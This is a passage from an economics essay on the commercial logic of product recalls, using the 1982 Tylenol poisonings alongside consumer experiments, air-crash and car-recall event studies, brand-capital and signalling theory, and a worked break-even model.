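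The company's most encouraging result was that frequent users were much more inclined to return than occasional ones. Burke thought this was because people had first taken Tylenol in hospital or on a doctor's advice, when they were unwell and needed to trust someone. Moore suggested instead that people who had chosen Tylenol to avoid the side effects of aspirin might be the least willing to risk taking it now. The survey results supported Burke's view, at least for regular users.

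Habit, as well as trust, could explain why consumers came back. Frequent users had taken Tylenol many times without harm and were used to buying it. After the second poisoning, Mark Moriarty, a marketing professor at Purdue University, told The Christian Science Monitor that people weigh such setbacks against long good experience and that there is "a lot of inertia" in what they buy. Inertia would help any established brand, regardless of how its owner behaved.

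### What experiments show about a firm's response

If blame did not drive customers away, a generous response might still have helped bring them back. Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994), in *The Hidden Crisis in Product-harm Crisis Management*, tested this idea on 384 consumers. Half read about a hair-drier that gave its users electric shocks, and half about an apple juice whose concentrate contained synthetic ingredients, some possibly poisonous. The cases were real, but the researchers invented the company names so that nobody would already have an opinion of the companies.

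The scenarios varied the company's reputation (high or low), the reaction of the press and regulators (good or bad), and the company's response. The company denied responsibility, recalled the product only after an agency ordered it to, recalled it voluntarily, or made what the researchers called a "super-effort". A super-effort meant showing concern for consumers, communicating honestly, advertising the recall widely and making it easy, perhaps with coupons or free samples. Johnson & Johnson's conduct after 5 October 1982 fits that description closely. There were 16 versions of each story, and 12 people read each version.

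Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the episode would put them off the company's other products, with 7 meaning it definitely would not. For the hair-drier, the average rose from 2.35 after a denial to 2.48 after an ordered recall, 2.67 after a voluntary recall and 3.06 after a super-effort. This is only weak evidence that generous recalls help, because differences of that size would occur by chance more than one time in twenty, the usual limit, even if the response made no difference. In the apple juice case, the response had no significant effect on future purchases. Even after a super-effort, the hair-drier average was well below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader was still put off.

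Reputation had a stronger and more consistent effect. In the hair-drier case, high-reputation companies scored 2.9 and low-reputation ones 2.3, and reputation also mattered for the juice. Favourable reactions from the press and regulators helped too, with scores of 2.8 against 2.4 for the hair-drier. A firm cannot simply choose to have a good reputation or favourable reactions on the day of a crisis.

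The question about other products was pressing for Johnson & Johnson. Siomkos and Kurzbard argue that large companies have some protection because few shoppers know which brands they own. Few connect Bisquick with Betty Crocker, for example, though General Mills makes both. Johnson & Johnson quickly lost that protection. Moore reported that the share of consumers who knew it owned Tylenol rose from under 1% to more than 47% within two months. This gave the parent company its own reason to respond well.

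A voluntary recall may also reduce how much people blame the firm. Siomkos (1999) later studied the same three factors in *On achieving exoneration after a product safety industrial crisis* and found that consumers held companies least responsible when they had recalled the product voluntarily and outsiders had reacted favourably. By the time of the survey, the 87% who cleared Johnson & Johnson had seen the recall and weeks of largely sympathetic news, so they may not have been judging the facts of the crime alone.

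A more generous response to a crisis does not always help a firm more. Siomkos and Kurzbard warned that a large effort could prolong a crisis by keeping it in people's minds. In Coombs's research, a full apology for an accident protected a firm's reputation no better than an excuse did, if the firm also showed concern for the victims and explained what it was doing to fix the problem. *Marketing Professors*, in UConn Today, reports that Stefan Hock and Sascha Raithel found that consumers judge companies more harshly when they are overly generous in a recall. An extravagant response can make people think the problem is worse than they had heard. Johnson & Johnson ran little risk of this, because seven people had died and 94% of consumers already knew.

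### Why the same response works for some firms and not others

Niraj Dawar and Madan Pillutla published three studies in 2000 on how customers' prior expectations of a firm affect how they see its response to a crisis. The first examined a real case in which glass fragments turned up in a leading brand of instant coffee in a large European country. The company recalled the coffee and reintroduced it in a newly labelled package. During the week of the news, interviewers telephoned recent buyers of that brand or its main rival, and 178 gave usable answers.

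The affected brand's customers and the rival's customers both thought the danger moderate, and both rated the company's conduct a little over 4 out of 5. But when asked whether they would buy the affected brand in future, its own customers averaged 4.47 out of 5 and the rival's customers 3.28. Among the brand's own customers, those who thought the company had behaved responsibly were more likely to say they would buy again, while their view of the danger made no detectable difference. Among the rival's customers, only their view of the danger mattered.

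This closely parallels the gap between frequent and occasional Tylenol users, and suggests that a responsible recall mainly helps a firm keep its existing customers. The parallel is limited, though, because Tylenol's own users were frightened. Also, in the coffee survey, people's views of the danger and of the company's conduct together accounted for only 16% of the variation in buying plans among the brand's customers and 10% among the rival's.

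Dawar and Pillutla then ran an experiment with 195 business students and an invented soft drink called Vesuvio. Some students read that its maker had a spotless thirty-year record and a recent award from consumers, while others read only that it had been in business for thirty years. All except a comparison group then read that some cans had rusted on the inside because shops were selling old stock. In one version, the maker apologised, recalled the cans and compensated buyers. In another, it published a notice that offered none of these, and in a third it refused to comment. The researchers combined ten ratings of the brand, including trust, quality and willingness to buy, into a single score with an average of zero.

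Among students who expected much of the firm, those who read about a full recall rated the brand higher (0.66) than those who read about no crisis (0.08). For the firm with the plain record, a full recall only prevented a loss (0.04 against 0.11). The half-hearted notice cut that firm's score to −0.95, but the admired firm scored 0.40 with the same notice, about as well as with a full recall.

The gain did not recur in a test with real brands. The researchers told 175 students that laptops had exploded and injured people's hands and faces, and this time the cause lay inside the company. The brands were Compaq, from which students expected a lot, and Zeos, from which they expected little.

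| What the company did | Compaq | Zeos |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| Apology, recall and compensation | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| Announcement without apology or remedy | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| No response | 0.43 | −1.20 |

Even when Compaq stayed silent, its loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Zeos lost heavily whatever it did, and a full recall only reduced the loss. The researchers changed both the source of the fault and the kind of brand between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change removed the gain. Dawar and Pillutla suspected that opinions formed a few minutes earlier about an imaginary firm are easier to raise. They also thought that the maker of Vesuvio may have seemed altruistic because it took responsibility for something that was not directly its fault. Neither experiment tested Tylenol's combination of an outside cause, as in the Vesuvio story, and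 an established reputation, like Compaq's.

### What laboratory studies cannot show

Much of what researchers know about blame comes from experiments of this kind. *Marketing research on product-harm crises* (Cleeren, Dekimpe and van Heerde, 2017) reviewed 25 articles from leading marketing journals, seven of which relied mainly on laboratory experiments, mostly about fictitious crises. Such experiments are good at isolating causes because the researcher can change the firm's response while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real recall.

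But the participants in these experiments spent no money and faced no danger. They read a few pages and filled in a form minutes later, with no rival brand on offer, no coupon and no relative warning them off. A stated intention to buy depends on circumstances that may soon change. Half or more of Tylenol's users told pollsters, before the sealed package and the coupons arrived, that they were unlikely to buy it again, yet the brand won back most of its lost share within a year. The experiments also did not test how long an effect lasts, or whether the goodwill from a super-effort is worth its cost.

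### Fault and fear after air crashes

Investors' reactions to air crashes offer a check based on decisions that involved real money. The economists Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared airlines' share prices after crashes that were the airline's fault and crashes that were not. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of research on airline safety, gives their results for 56 fatal crashes between 1964 and 1987. After the 34 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% more in one day, and 2.3% more over two days, than the movement of the whole market would predict, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors did not penalise airlines for the other 22 crashes.

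That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Rose points out that the estimated fall after the blameless crashes was still about half as large as after pilot error, though very imprecise, and that a statistical test could not rule out equal falls in the two groups. The sorting of crashes was also open to revision. An earlier version of the study, summarised in the Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* (1988), counted 31 crashes as pilot error and 25 as not the airline's fault, and reported a 2.4% loss for the first group and no reaction for the second. A later study of aircraft manufacturers, Krieger and Chen's *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (2015), also suggests that fault matters. It found that a typical accident cost the manufacturer nearly half a percent of its share value, with a striking difference depending on who might be at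 fault.

Insurance premiums help to explain why fault should matter. According to Maloney's notes, premiums rose after crashes that were the airline's fault and not after the others. Insurers care about the chance of having to pay for another crash, not about punishing the airline. A pilot's error may be a sign of poor training or overwork, and so of more errors to come, while a crash that the airline could not have prevented reveals little about its next flight. Blame and the risk of a repeat therefore usually go together for airlines. Tylenol's maker was blameless, but the risk of another poisoning remained, which is why sales of the brand could fall by four-fifths.

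Rose estimates that higher premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the fall in share value. Mitchell and Maloney attribute the rest to lost trust among passengers, but the evidence for this from ticket sales is weak. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that accidents had almost no effect on demand before the government deregulated American airlines in 1978. For 13 later accidents, Rose reports an estimated loss of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it within two months, but the estimate was only marginally significant.

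Many passengers avoided the DC-10 after a United Airlines flight crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, but bookings soon recovered. Early reports suspected the design of the aircraft's hydraulic system. Arnold Barnett and two colleagues examined travel agents' bookings on 14 routes. In the first two weeks, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. By the eighth week, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level, and the airlines did not appear to have cut fares to win passengers back. The DC-10 stayed in service throughout. Some of Tylenol's lost customers would probably have returned in the same way, whatever Johnson & Johnson had done.

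## What a costly withdrawal tells customers

The DC-10 kept flying and most of its passengers came back, so a firm can recover some frightened customers without withdrawing anything. The Tylenol recall was worth its cost only if it brought back people who would otherwise have stayed away, or brought them back sooner. Those people could not see cyanide inside a capsule or inspect McNeil's management, so they had to judge both by what the company did.

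### Why a trusted brand costs more

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, the economists Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what keeps a seller honest when no court can enforce its promises. They considered qualities that buyers discover only after paying, such as the taste of a hamburger. They assumed that managers want only to get richer and "place no value on honesty per se". On that assumption, Johnson & Johnson's Credo is irrelevant, and only the prospect of lost business restrains the firm.

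Klein and Leffler showed that when competition has pushed the price down to cost, a firm will cheat even if every customer would learn of it at once and never buy from the firm again. The firm earns nothing extra on honest sales, so it loses nothing when those sales end, and it makes a one-time gain by selling a worse product at the old price. Customers who foresee this will pay only for the quality they can check before buying, and the better product will disappear from the market.

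The remedy is a price above cost. Let H be the extra profit that an honest firm earns in each period because customers pay more for its product. Let G be the profit it could make in a single period by selling them something worse at the same price, and let i be the interest rate. Earning H in every future period is worth H/i today, while earning G once, at the end of this period, is worth G/(1 + i). The firm therefore stays honest if

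H/i > G/(1 + i)

Keeping customers' trust must be worth more to the firm than exploiting it once. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium of $1 million a year is worth $20 million, so cheating would have to bring in more than $21 million in one year to be worthwhile. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, but Klein and Leffler found that a high enough premium still deters it unless, at that interest rate, a cheating firm could expand its output by more than 20 times. The premium can be smaller when people buy the product often, as they do with painkillers, because a cheating firm loses their business sooner.

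Firms compete for this premium by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as a sign, a logo or years of advertising, until the spending absorbs the premium. These purchases make up the firm's brand-name capital, which Klein and Leffler describe as a "hostage" that the firm loses if it cheats. Even an uninformative advertisement can therefore reassure people, since a company that has spent heavily on its name needs years of repeat business to earn the money back. Maloney remarks that, taken almost to absurdity, the argument means firms could reassure customers simply by burning money.

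Klein and Leffler use aspirin as their example from the painkiller market. Unbranded aspirin had 7% of the regular market but only 1% of the children's market. Apparently many people who say that all aspirin is alike still buy a brand for their children.

Tylenol offers some support for the theory. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses in 1982 far exceeded its direct costs. Of the later painkiller poisonings, only the 1986 Tylenol case brought significant losses, which Mitchell attributed to the other brands having much less brand-name capital to lose. Maloney adds that the advertising needed to restore Tylenol over the following year cost about as much as the stock-market losses. But McNeil had not cheated anyone, so although the losses show that the name was valuable, they don't show that fear of losing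 it had made the company careful.

Coca-Cola's 1985 change of formula provides more direct evidence that customers pay for consistency. In blind tests 60% of tasters had preferred the new drink, but public outcry made the company bring the old one back within three months. Maloney reports that Mitchell and Daniel Benjamin found that the premium Coca-Cola could charge for its syrup shrank by roughly as much as its share price had fallen.

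A price premium can guarantee quality only while the firm has later sales to lose. If customers know when a firm will stop trading, they expect it to cheat in its last period. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every period back to the present. A company close to bankruptcy, or about to drop a product anyway, likewise has little reason to pay for a recall to protect the name.

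A company with many products has more to lose from a failure in one of them, but only if customers would also buy less of the others. Johnson & Johnson's reputation for baby goods gave consumers no reason to trust Tylenol capsules while hardly any of them knew that it owned the brand. The news coverage made the connection widely known, which put that reputation at stake too.

### When an action is worth believing

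Brand-name capital gives a firm a reason to be careful. After an accident, customers also need to know which firms they can trust to fix the problem. Promises don't help much, because every firm will make them.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied the same problem in hiring. In his example, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. Education costs the less productive workers 1 per unit, counting effort as well as money, and the others half as much. He assumes that education does not make anyone better at the job.

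The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who met it would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the lower wage of 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is right to pay them more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1 everybody would meet it, above 2 nobody would, and in either case the employer would learn nothing.

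A *signal* is an action that informs others because it would cost an untrustworthy person or firm too much to copy. Expense alone is not enough, because if education had cost both groups the same, they would all have made the same choice.

Buying back and destroying bottles costs a firm about the same whether or not it can fix the fault. This is a problem for the usual reading of the Tylenol recall, in which the $100 million itself proved the company's good faith. After a withdrawal, a firm that has fixed the fault can sell a safe product for years, while one that hasn't puts the same danger back on the shelves and may lose its reputation a second time. Customers can therefore learn from a withdrawal only if a firm that cannot fix the fault would expect to end up worse off by copying it.

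### A break-even calculation

A small model makes this more exact. It is an illustration, built here around Tylenol and not taken from any published study, and it has six quantities:

- V is the value of the product line before any trouble.
- C is the cost of withdrawing the product, including the relaunch.
- r is the fraction of V that the firm keeps after withdrawing the product and bringing it back.
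- k is the fraction of V that it keeps if harm happens while the product stays on sale.
- L is the liability for that harm.
- q is the chance, if the firm carries on selling, of harm that someone traces to the firm.

If the firm withdraws, it ends up with rV − C. If it carries on, it keeps V when nothing happens, and is left with kV − L when harm occurs and people trace it to the product. On average, carrying on is worth

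(1 − q)V + q(kV − L) = V − q[(1 − k)V + L]

Setting this equal to rV − C gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of a traced, harmful accident above which withdrawing costs the firm less than carrying on:

q* = [C + (1 − r)V] / [(1 − k)V + L]

The top line is what the firm gives up by withdrawing, and the bottom line is what it loses in an accident.

If V is 100, the other amounts are percentages of the product line's value. TIME reported that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 7% and was back to nearly 29% a year after the recall, which suggests k = 0.2 and r = 0.83. If C is 10 and L is 20, withdrawing costs 10 + 17 = 27 and an accident costs 80 + 20 = 100, so the break-even probability of an accident is 27%.

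The figure for L is only an assumption, but the figure for C is roughly right for Tylenol. Johnson & Johnson's shares stood at about $46 on the night before the poisonings, as Moore reported. If Tylenol made up about 17% of that price, as it did of the company's profits, it was worth nearly $8 a share. The recall alone cost about 27 cents a share after tax, or 3 to 4% of Tylenol's value. TIME's later estimate of $300 million for the recall and promotion together would raise that to about 10%.

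Two of the inputs matter most, the fraction of the business that survives a withdrawal and the size of the liability. Here is how the break-even probability changes with each, keeping C at 10 and k at 0.2:

| Fraction kept after withdrawal (r) | L = 0 | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.83 | 34% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.97 | 16% | 13% | 7% |

The bottom row uses Tylenol's market share in 1985, which was 34%, compared with 35% originally. When L is 20, each additional percentage point of the business lost to a withdrawal raises the break-even probability by one point. Higher liability lowers that probability, so a firm that expects to pay more for an accident should withdraw at a smaller risk of one.

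The number with the weakest support is k. Tylenol's share fell to 7% in a year when the company recalled its capsules, and there is no record of what would have happened without a recall. That 7% was also a low point, whereas k should measure lasting damage, and the DC-10 bookings suggest that some customers would have returned. If the brand had kept half its value without a recall, the break-even probability would be 39%.

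### Before and after the first death

Most firms with a suspect product can only guess at q, the probability that the product will cause harm and that the harm will be traced to it. For Tylenol, q was close to 1 from the first morning, because people had already died and the news had linked their deaths to the brand. Burke could not prevent that harm or keep it from being traced.

The comparison is simpler once q is 1. The firm is liable for past deaths whether or not it withdraws, so that part of L drops out. It keeps 20 if it carries on and 83 − 10 = 73 if it withdraws. Burke could not know in October that r would be 0.83, and Moore reported in November that some analysts thought Tylenol would be lucky to reach half of the following year's expected sales. But even if r had been 0.5, withdrawing would have left 40, twice as much as carrying on. A recall would have been the wrong commercial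 choice only if the brand could have recovered most of its value without one.

The position is different if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a firm's engineers put the chance of a traced accident at 10%. Managers who withdrew the product would have to tell the owners that they had given up 27 to avoid an expected loss of 10. The owners would see the cost, but not any accident that the withdrawal had prevented. The announcement might also be the first that customers had heard of any danger, which could lower r, and investors tend to take early recalls as bad news.

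A firm in that position may still have good reasons to withdraw, because q* is based only on the firm's own losses. If the victims' losses exceed what the firm would have to pay them, a withdrawal can be right for the public at a probability well below 27%.

The speed of tracing matters as well. Cyanide in a capsule is unmistakable, and a lot number on the bottle led straight to McNeil. Harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, was much harder to trace. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, estimated that the drug might have caused a few thousand fatal heart attacks at most, compared with 950,000 heart-attack victims a year from all causes. No individual patient could be sure that the drug was responsible, so q can be low even when a product is dangerous.

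The same numbers show when a withdrawal would work as a signal. Suppose that nobody has been hurt yet and q is 50%. A firm that can cure the fault gets 73 by withdrawing and 50 by carrying on, so it withdraws. A firm that cannot cure the fault might also withdraw, hoping customers will think it can. If they do, it also comes back with 83 − 10 = 73, but it still faces a 50% chance of an accident, which would cost it 80% of the remaining 83, plus the liability, or about 86 in all. Withdrawing is worth about 30 to it on average, so it does better to carry on and get 50. At these values, such a firm would never gain by copying, whatever q is, so customers would be right to trust a firm that withdrew.

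After a public accident, this no longer holds. A firm that cannot cure the fault now has only 20 left, and a 50% chance of a second accident reduces that to 2. Copying the recall is still worth about 30. Any maker in Tylenol's position would have gained from a recall if customers took it as proof of safety, so customers had little reason to take it that way. Removing the bottles was reason enough for the recall, but the recall by itself could not show that the next bottle would be safe.

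This may help explain why so many Tylenol users who did not blame the company still planned to avoid its capsules after the recall. The new package came about five weeks later, and anyone could look at it.

### When customers learn little from a withdrawal

In a review of the research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) list several ways scholars have interpreted recalls, including as a sign of low quality, an act of social responsibility and a disclosure of bad news. Customers may see a recall as a sign of low quality or as bad news even when the firm intends it as an act of social responsibility.

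Customers have the least reason to credit a firm for a withdrawal that a government ordered, since a careless firm would have to obey too. Spence used "signal" for things people can change about themselves and "index" for things they can't. An ordered recall is closer to an index, and customers learn something about the product from it but almost nothing about the management. They could learn nothing about Johnson & Johnson from Tylenol's disappearance in Chicago, because Jane Byrne banned it there. The recall could show what the company would do by choice only outside the city.

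*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) models a market in which firms do not choose whether to recall a product. Defects come to light at random, though less often in firms that try harder, and the law makes the seller compensate its customers in full. Customers take each defect as evidence of low effort, so the price they will pay drops, then climbs until the next defect. The firm tries harder as time passes because it has more to lose. When the model is fitted to recalls by makers of transport equipment between 1978 and 2007, reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. A recall cannot improve a firm's reputation in this model, which is reasonable for defects that a firm must disclose but leaves out the decision that Burke faced.

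Customers learn little from a cheap withdrawal, because a careless firm can afford one too. Almost any drug maker would have recalled the two suspect lots, as Johnson & Johnson did at first. Insurance could have made the national recall cheap as well, and few customers can have known that the company wasn't insured for it.

When a firm changes a formula or a factory machine after an accident, customers can't see the repair and have to rely on the firm's word, which the accident has called into question. Klein and Leffler's theory explains why the seals were so useful. The more of a product's quality buyers can check before they pay, the less they need to trust the seller. Customers still had to trust McNeil about the powder in the capsule, but they could check for themselves whether anyone had opened the bottle. The death in 1986 showed that this check was imperfect.

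Courts, lawyers and past customers may treat a recall as a confession, and Ben-Shahar examined what happens when they do. In his model, a product causes harm H with probability q, and a recall prevents future harm but cannot undo harm to earlier buyers. Let a be the ratio of the quantity already sold to the quantity the firm would go on to sell. If the firm says nothing, a victim has only a probability p of winning compensation. After a recall, every past victim sues and wins.

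A firm that carries on earns V from further sales but expects to pay qp(1 + a)H. A firm that recalls earns nothing more and expects to pay qaH. It therefore recalls only if

V < qH[p − a(1 − p)]

Society would want a recall whenever V < qHp. The firm's threshold is lower, so it leaves some products on sale that it ought to withdraw. If the firm has already sold as much as it expects to sell in future, and half of all victims could make it pay without a recall, the bracket is zero and the firm never recalls, however dangerous the product. If nine in ten could, the bracket is 0.8, close to the ideal 0.9, so the distortion is small.

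Ben-Shahar presents evidence that recalls set off large numbers of lawsuits. Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it in 2001, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year of the recall, it faced close to 15,000. Evidence of the risk was strengthening at the time of the recall, so some of those suits would probably have followed anyway. In the break-even model, a withdrawal that brought on extra claims worth 20 would raise q* from 27% to 47%.

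Heavier liability encourages a firm to withdraw a product when it covers accidents the withdrawal would prevent, but discourages it when the withdrawal itself brings on the liability. Ben-Shahar concluded that courts should reduce what a firm owes after a recall. In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua (2011) studied customers who ignore a recall and keep the product. If the firm stays fully liable to them, it gains less from recalling and may do so too rarely, or pay people too little for the trouble of returning the product. More customers return the product if keeping it means losing the right to sue.

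Almost none of this applied to Tylenol. The public already knew about the deaths, so the recall gave past buyers no new reason to sue. Few people thought the company had poisoned its own capsules, so withdrawing them was not an admission of fault. A company that had caused the defect itself could not count on people seeing its recall the same way.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The people who died in 1982 were Tylenol customers, and k was so low because other customers could imagine themselves in their place. When a product hurts people who never bought it, its buyers may keep buying it, and k stays near 1.

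Evidence for this comes from *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015), which studied listed companies that British financial regulators penalised for misconduct between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, and British investors almost never sued afterwards, so the share price on the day of the announcement gave an unusually clean measure of reputational damage. On average, firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines, but only when they had wronged customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, such as people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. The study covers financial misconduct, not dangerous goods, and a sufficiently shocking injury to bystanders might also put buyers off.

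Harm to outsiders then counts in the model only through L. If customers are neither frightened by the accident nor put off by the withdrawal, k and r are both 1 and q* = C/L. With C at 10 and L at 20, the firm should withdraw only if the chance of a traced accident is above 50%. If the withdrawal drives away customers as it did for Tylenol, r is 0.83 and withdrawing costs 27 to avoid a liability of 20, which is a loss even when the accident is certain. Such a firm has a commercial reason to withdraw only if a court or a government can make the liability large enough.

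## How investors react to recalls

Most of the cost of a recall depends on whether customers come back, so it can't be measured when the recall is announced. Shareholders have to estimate it immediately, because a share's price depends on the profits they expect the firm to earn. If the price falls suddenly on news of a recall, the fall reflects their estimate of what the recall will cost the firm. Since the 1980s, economists have used these falls to study whether recalls cost firms more than the refunds and repairs, and whether firms lose less by recalling early.

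### How an event study works

An *event study* measures how far a share price moved when news arrived, leaving out the part of the movement that the whole market explains. What remains is the *abnormal return*. Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013), in *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*, set out the usual steps. They took 120 ordinary trading days for each firm, stopping shortly before the recall so that rumours would not distort the estimate, and fitted a straight line:

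R = α + βM + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return of the whole market. The slope β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, α is its average drift when the market stands still, and ε is whatever the line fails to explain. On the day of the recall,

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion announces a recall, and its α is 0.02% and its β is 1.1. The market rises 1% that day, so the share's predicted return is 0.02% + 1.1 × 1% = 1.12%. The share falls 2% instead, so its abnormal return is −3.12%, a loss of $156 million. The next day the market falls 0.5% and the predicted return is −0.53%, but the share falls only 0.2%, so its abnormal return is +0.33%. The two-day loss is 2.79%, or about $140 million. If refunds and repairs cost $40 million after tax, investors expect to lose another $100 million from other sources, such as lawsuits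 or lost customers.

A share's price also moves for reasons unrelated to the recall. Researchers therefore divide each abnormal return by the share's usual unexplained daily movement and combine the results for many firms. If the share in the example usually strays from the line by 1.5%, its first-day fall is about twice its usual movement. A movement that large would happen by chance on fewer than one day in twenty. With 25 firms, an average fall of only 0.4 times the usual movement would be equally unlikely, because the test multiplies the average by the square root of the number of firms.

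The method works only if the news was a surprise, investors took it in quickly, and nothing else important happened to the firm in the same few days. The Tylenol poisonings were a surprise, but many recalls are not, and that matters a great deal when researchers compare firms that acted early with firms that waited.

### What Johnson & Johnson's shares lost

Johnson & Johnson's shares had doubled in two years, from the low $20s to $46 1/8 on the night before the poisonings. Moore reported that they fell seven points within a few days and then recovered to the low $40s. The recall cost the company $50 million after tax, or 27 cents a share, so there were about 185 million shares, and the seven-point fall reduced the company's market value by roughly $1.3 billion, about 26 times the cost of the recall.

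The initial fall was also nearly as large as Tylenol's entire value, which was a little under $8 a share judging by its part of the company's profits. For a few days, investors seem to have agreed with the marketing experts who thought the brand was finished.

In hindsight, investors were too gloomy. If a brand worth $8 a share permanently loses 17% of its sales, and the recall and relaunch cost another 10% of its value, the loss is about $2 a share. The price in the low 40s reflected that loss more accurately than the price during the first panic. But part of the original $46 price may have rested on McNeil's hopes of winning more than half the market, which the poisonings also set back.

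Mitchell took Johnson & Johnson's stock-market loss as evidence of lost brand-name capital. The loss exceeded both the direct costs and the losses that the company shared with other makers of pain relievers. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992), put the decline in the company's market value at about 29%, or $2.31 billion.

A 29% loss is about $12 a share, far more than Moore's seven points and more than Tylenol can have been worth. Share prices in general rose strongly in the autumn of 1982, so an estimate that adjusts for the market will be larger than the raw fall. Investors may also have feared for the rest of the company, as Burke did for the Johnson & Johnson name. But an estimate that covers several weeks also includes the effects of anything else that happened to the company in that time, so 29% is probably best read as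 an upper limit on the loss caused by the poisonings.

Maloney's claim that the relaunch advertising cost about as much as the stock-market losses does not fit these numbers. TIME estimated the cost of the recall and all the promotion together at $300 million, less than a quarter of the smaller loss figure, $1.3 billion. A $1.3 billion advertising bill would have been more than three times Tylenol's yearly sales. Either Maloney was using a much smaller measure of the loss or the comparison is wrong.

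Damage to reputation probably doesn't account for all of the loss above the direct cost, either. *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), a Virginia Tech thesis, re-examined Mitchell's analysis with other methods, including what it costs to develop a brand and how much income the name adds. It treats the poisonings as only a possible cause of the fall in brand value. A fall in share price can also reflect lawsuits and regulation, as *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* shows for the recall of Firestone tyres linked to rollover accidents in the Ford Explorer. Bridgestone, which made the tyres, and Ford at first lost far more market value than the direct cost of the recall, but about as much as a near worst-case estimate that included lawsuits and the cost of complying with regulations.

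Lawsuits were a smaller worry for Johnson & Johnson because hardly anyone thought it had poisoned the capsules, so more of the fall in its share price must have come from lower expected sales. But the share price does not show how much of that was due to customers' fear of another poisoning and how much to a loss of trust in the company.

### The later poisonings

Johnson & Johnson's shares also fell after the 1986 poisoning, the only later case in which Mitchell found significant losses. The Los Angeles Times reported that they fell $3.75 to $48 in a single day, with more than nine million shares traded, and $5.50 over the week. The week's fall was about 10%, compared with 15% in the first days of the 1982 crisis. If the number of shares had not changed much, the company lost about $1 billion in market value that week, about twelve times the $85 million it later charged against its profits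 for giving up capsules.

Mitchell attributed the difference between Tylenol and the other poisoned painkillers to brand-name capital, but it could also be explained more simply by each brand's share of its company's value. If a brand makes up 2% of a large company's value and a poisoning destroys a fifth of the brand's value, the share price should fall by 0.4%. That is well within an ordinary day's movement, so an event study would show no significant effect despite the damage to the brand.

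Evidence from the car industry partly supports Mitchell's reading. *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999, found that firms with strong reputations suffered larger stock market losses when they recalled their products. The losses were smaller if few rivals had an equally good reputation, or if the firm had a specialised identity.

In experiments on customers, by contrast, a good reputation protected a firm. The two results are compatible because a customer who trusts a carmaker may forgive it more easily, while an investor has already paid for that trust in the share price and has more to lose if it weakens. Tylenol's rivals sold the same drug, but none had its standing with doctors, and the car study found that firms without comparable rivals were safer.

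### The cost to other drug makers

Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain also followed 28 other pharmaceutical firms, whose shares did not fall noticeably around the poisonings. But around the proceedings that led to the new packaging rules, these firms lost an average of $310 million each in market value, or about $8.68 billion in all. This suggests that investors at first saw the poisonings as Johnson & Johnson's problem, and changed their minds when the government made every firm pay for seals.

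The timing of the losses is informative, but their total seems too large to reflect only the cost of seals. The FDA expected its rule to cost at most $40 million a year. Even if that cost continued forever, its present value at a 5% interest rate would be only $800 million. The highest later estimate of what the industry spent on equipment and packaging was $1 billion. Investors may also have expected stricter rules or lower pill sales.

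The method is also weaker here. When researchers study recalls by 28 firms on 28 different days, unrelated news tends to cancel out. A regulation affects all the firms on the same days, so the estimated cost of the rule includes the effect of any other news about drug companies in that period. The study gives better evidence of when the rivals lost value than of how much the rule cost them.

### Recalls of cars and drugs

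Poisonings are rare, and most recalls concern ordinary defects. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published the first influential study of such recalls in 1985. They found that when companies recalled drugs or cars, shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the products. Jovanovic interprets their results as a fall in value of twelve times the direct costs.

George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly challenged Jarrell and Peltzman's findings in 1988. They reanalyzed the data for 1975 to 1981, correcting what they saw as problems of method and reclassifying some of the recalls, and found "little evidence" of a significant effect on the recalling firms.

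The dispute affects Jovanovic's later estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. His model has to reproduce how far share prices fall relative to recall costs, and he cites the ratio of twelve for this. If Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly are right about cars, his figure for makers of transport equipment is probably too high.

Maloney points out that even a real fall in share price need not mean that buyers will pay less for the product. The firm may instead have lost goodwill among its dealers, agents and franchisees.

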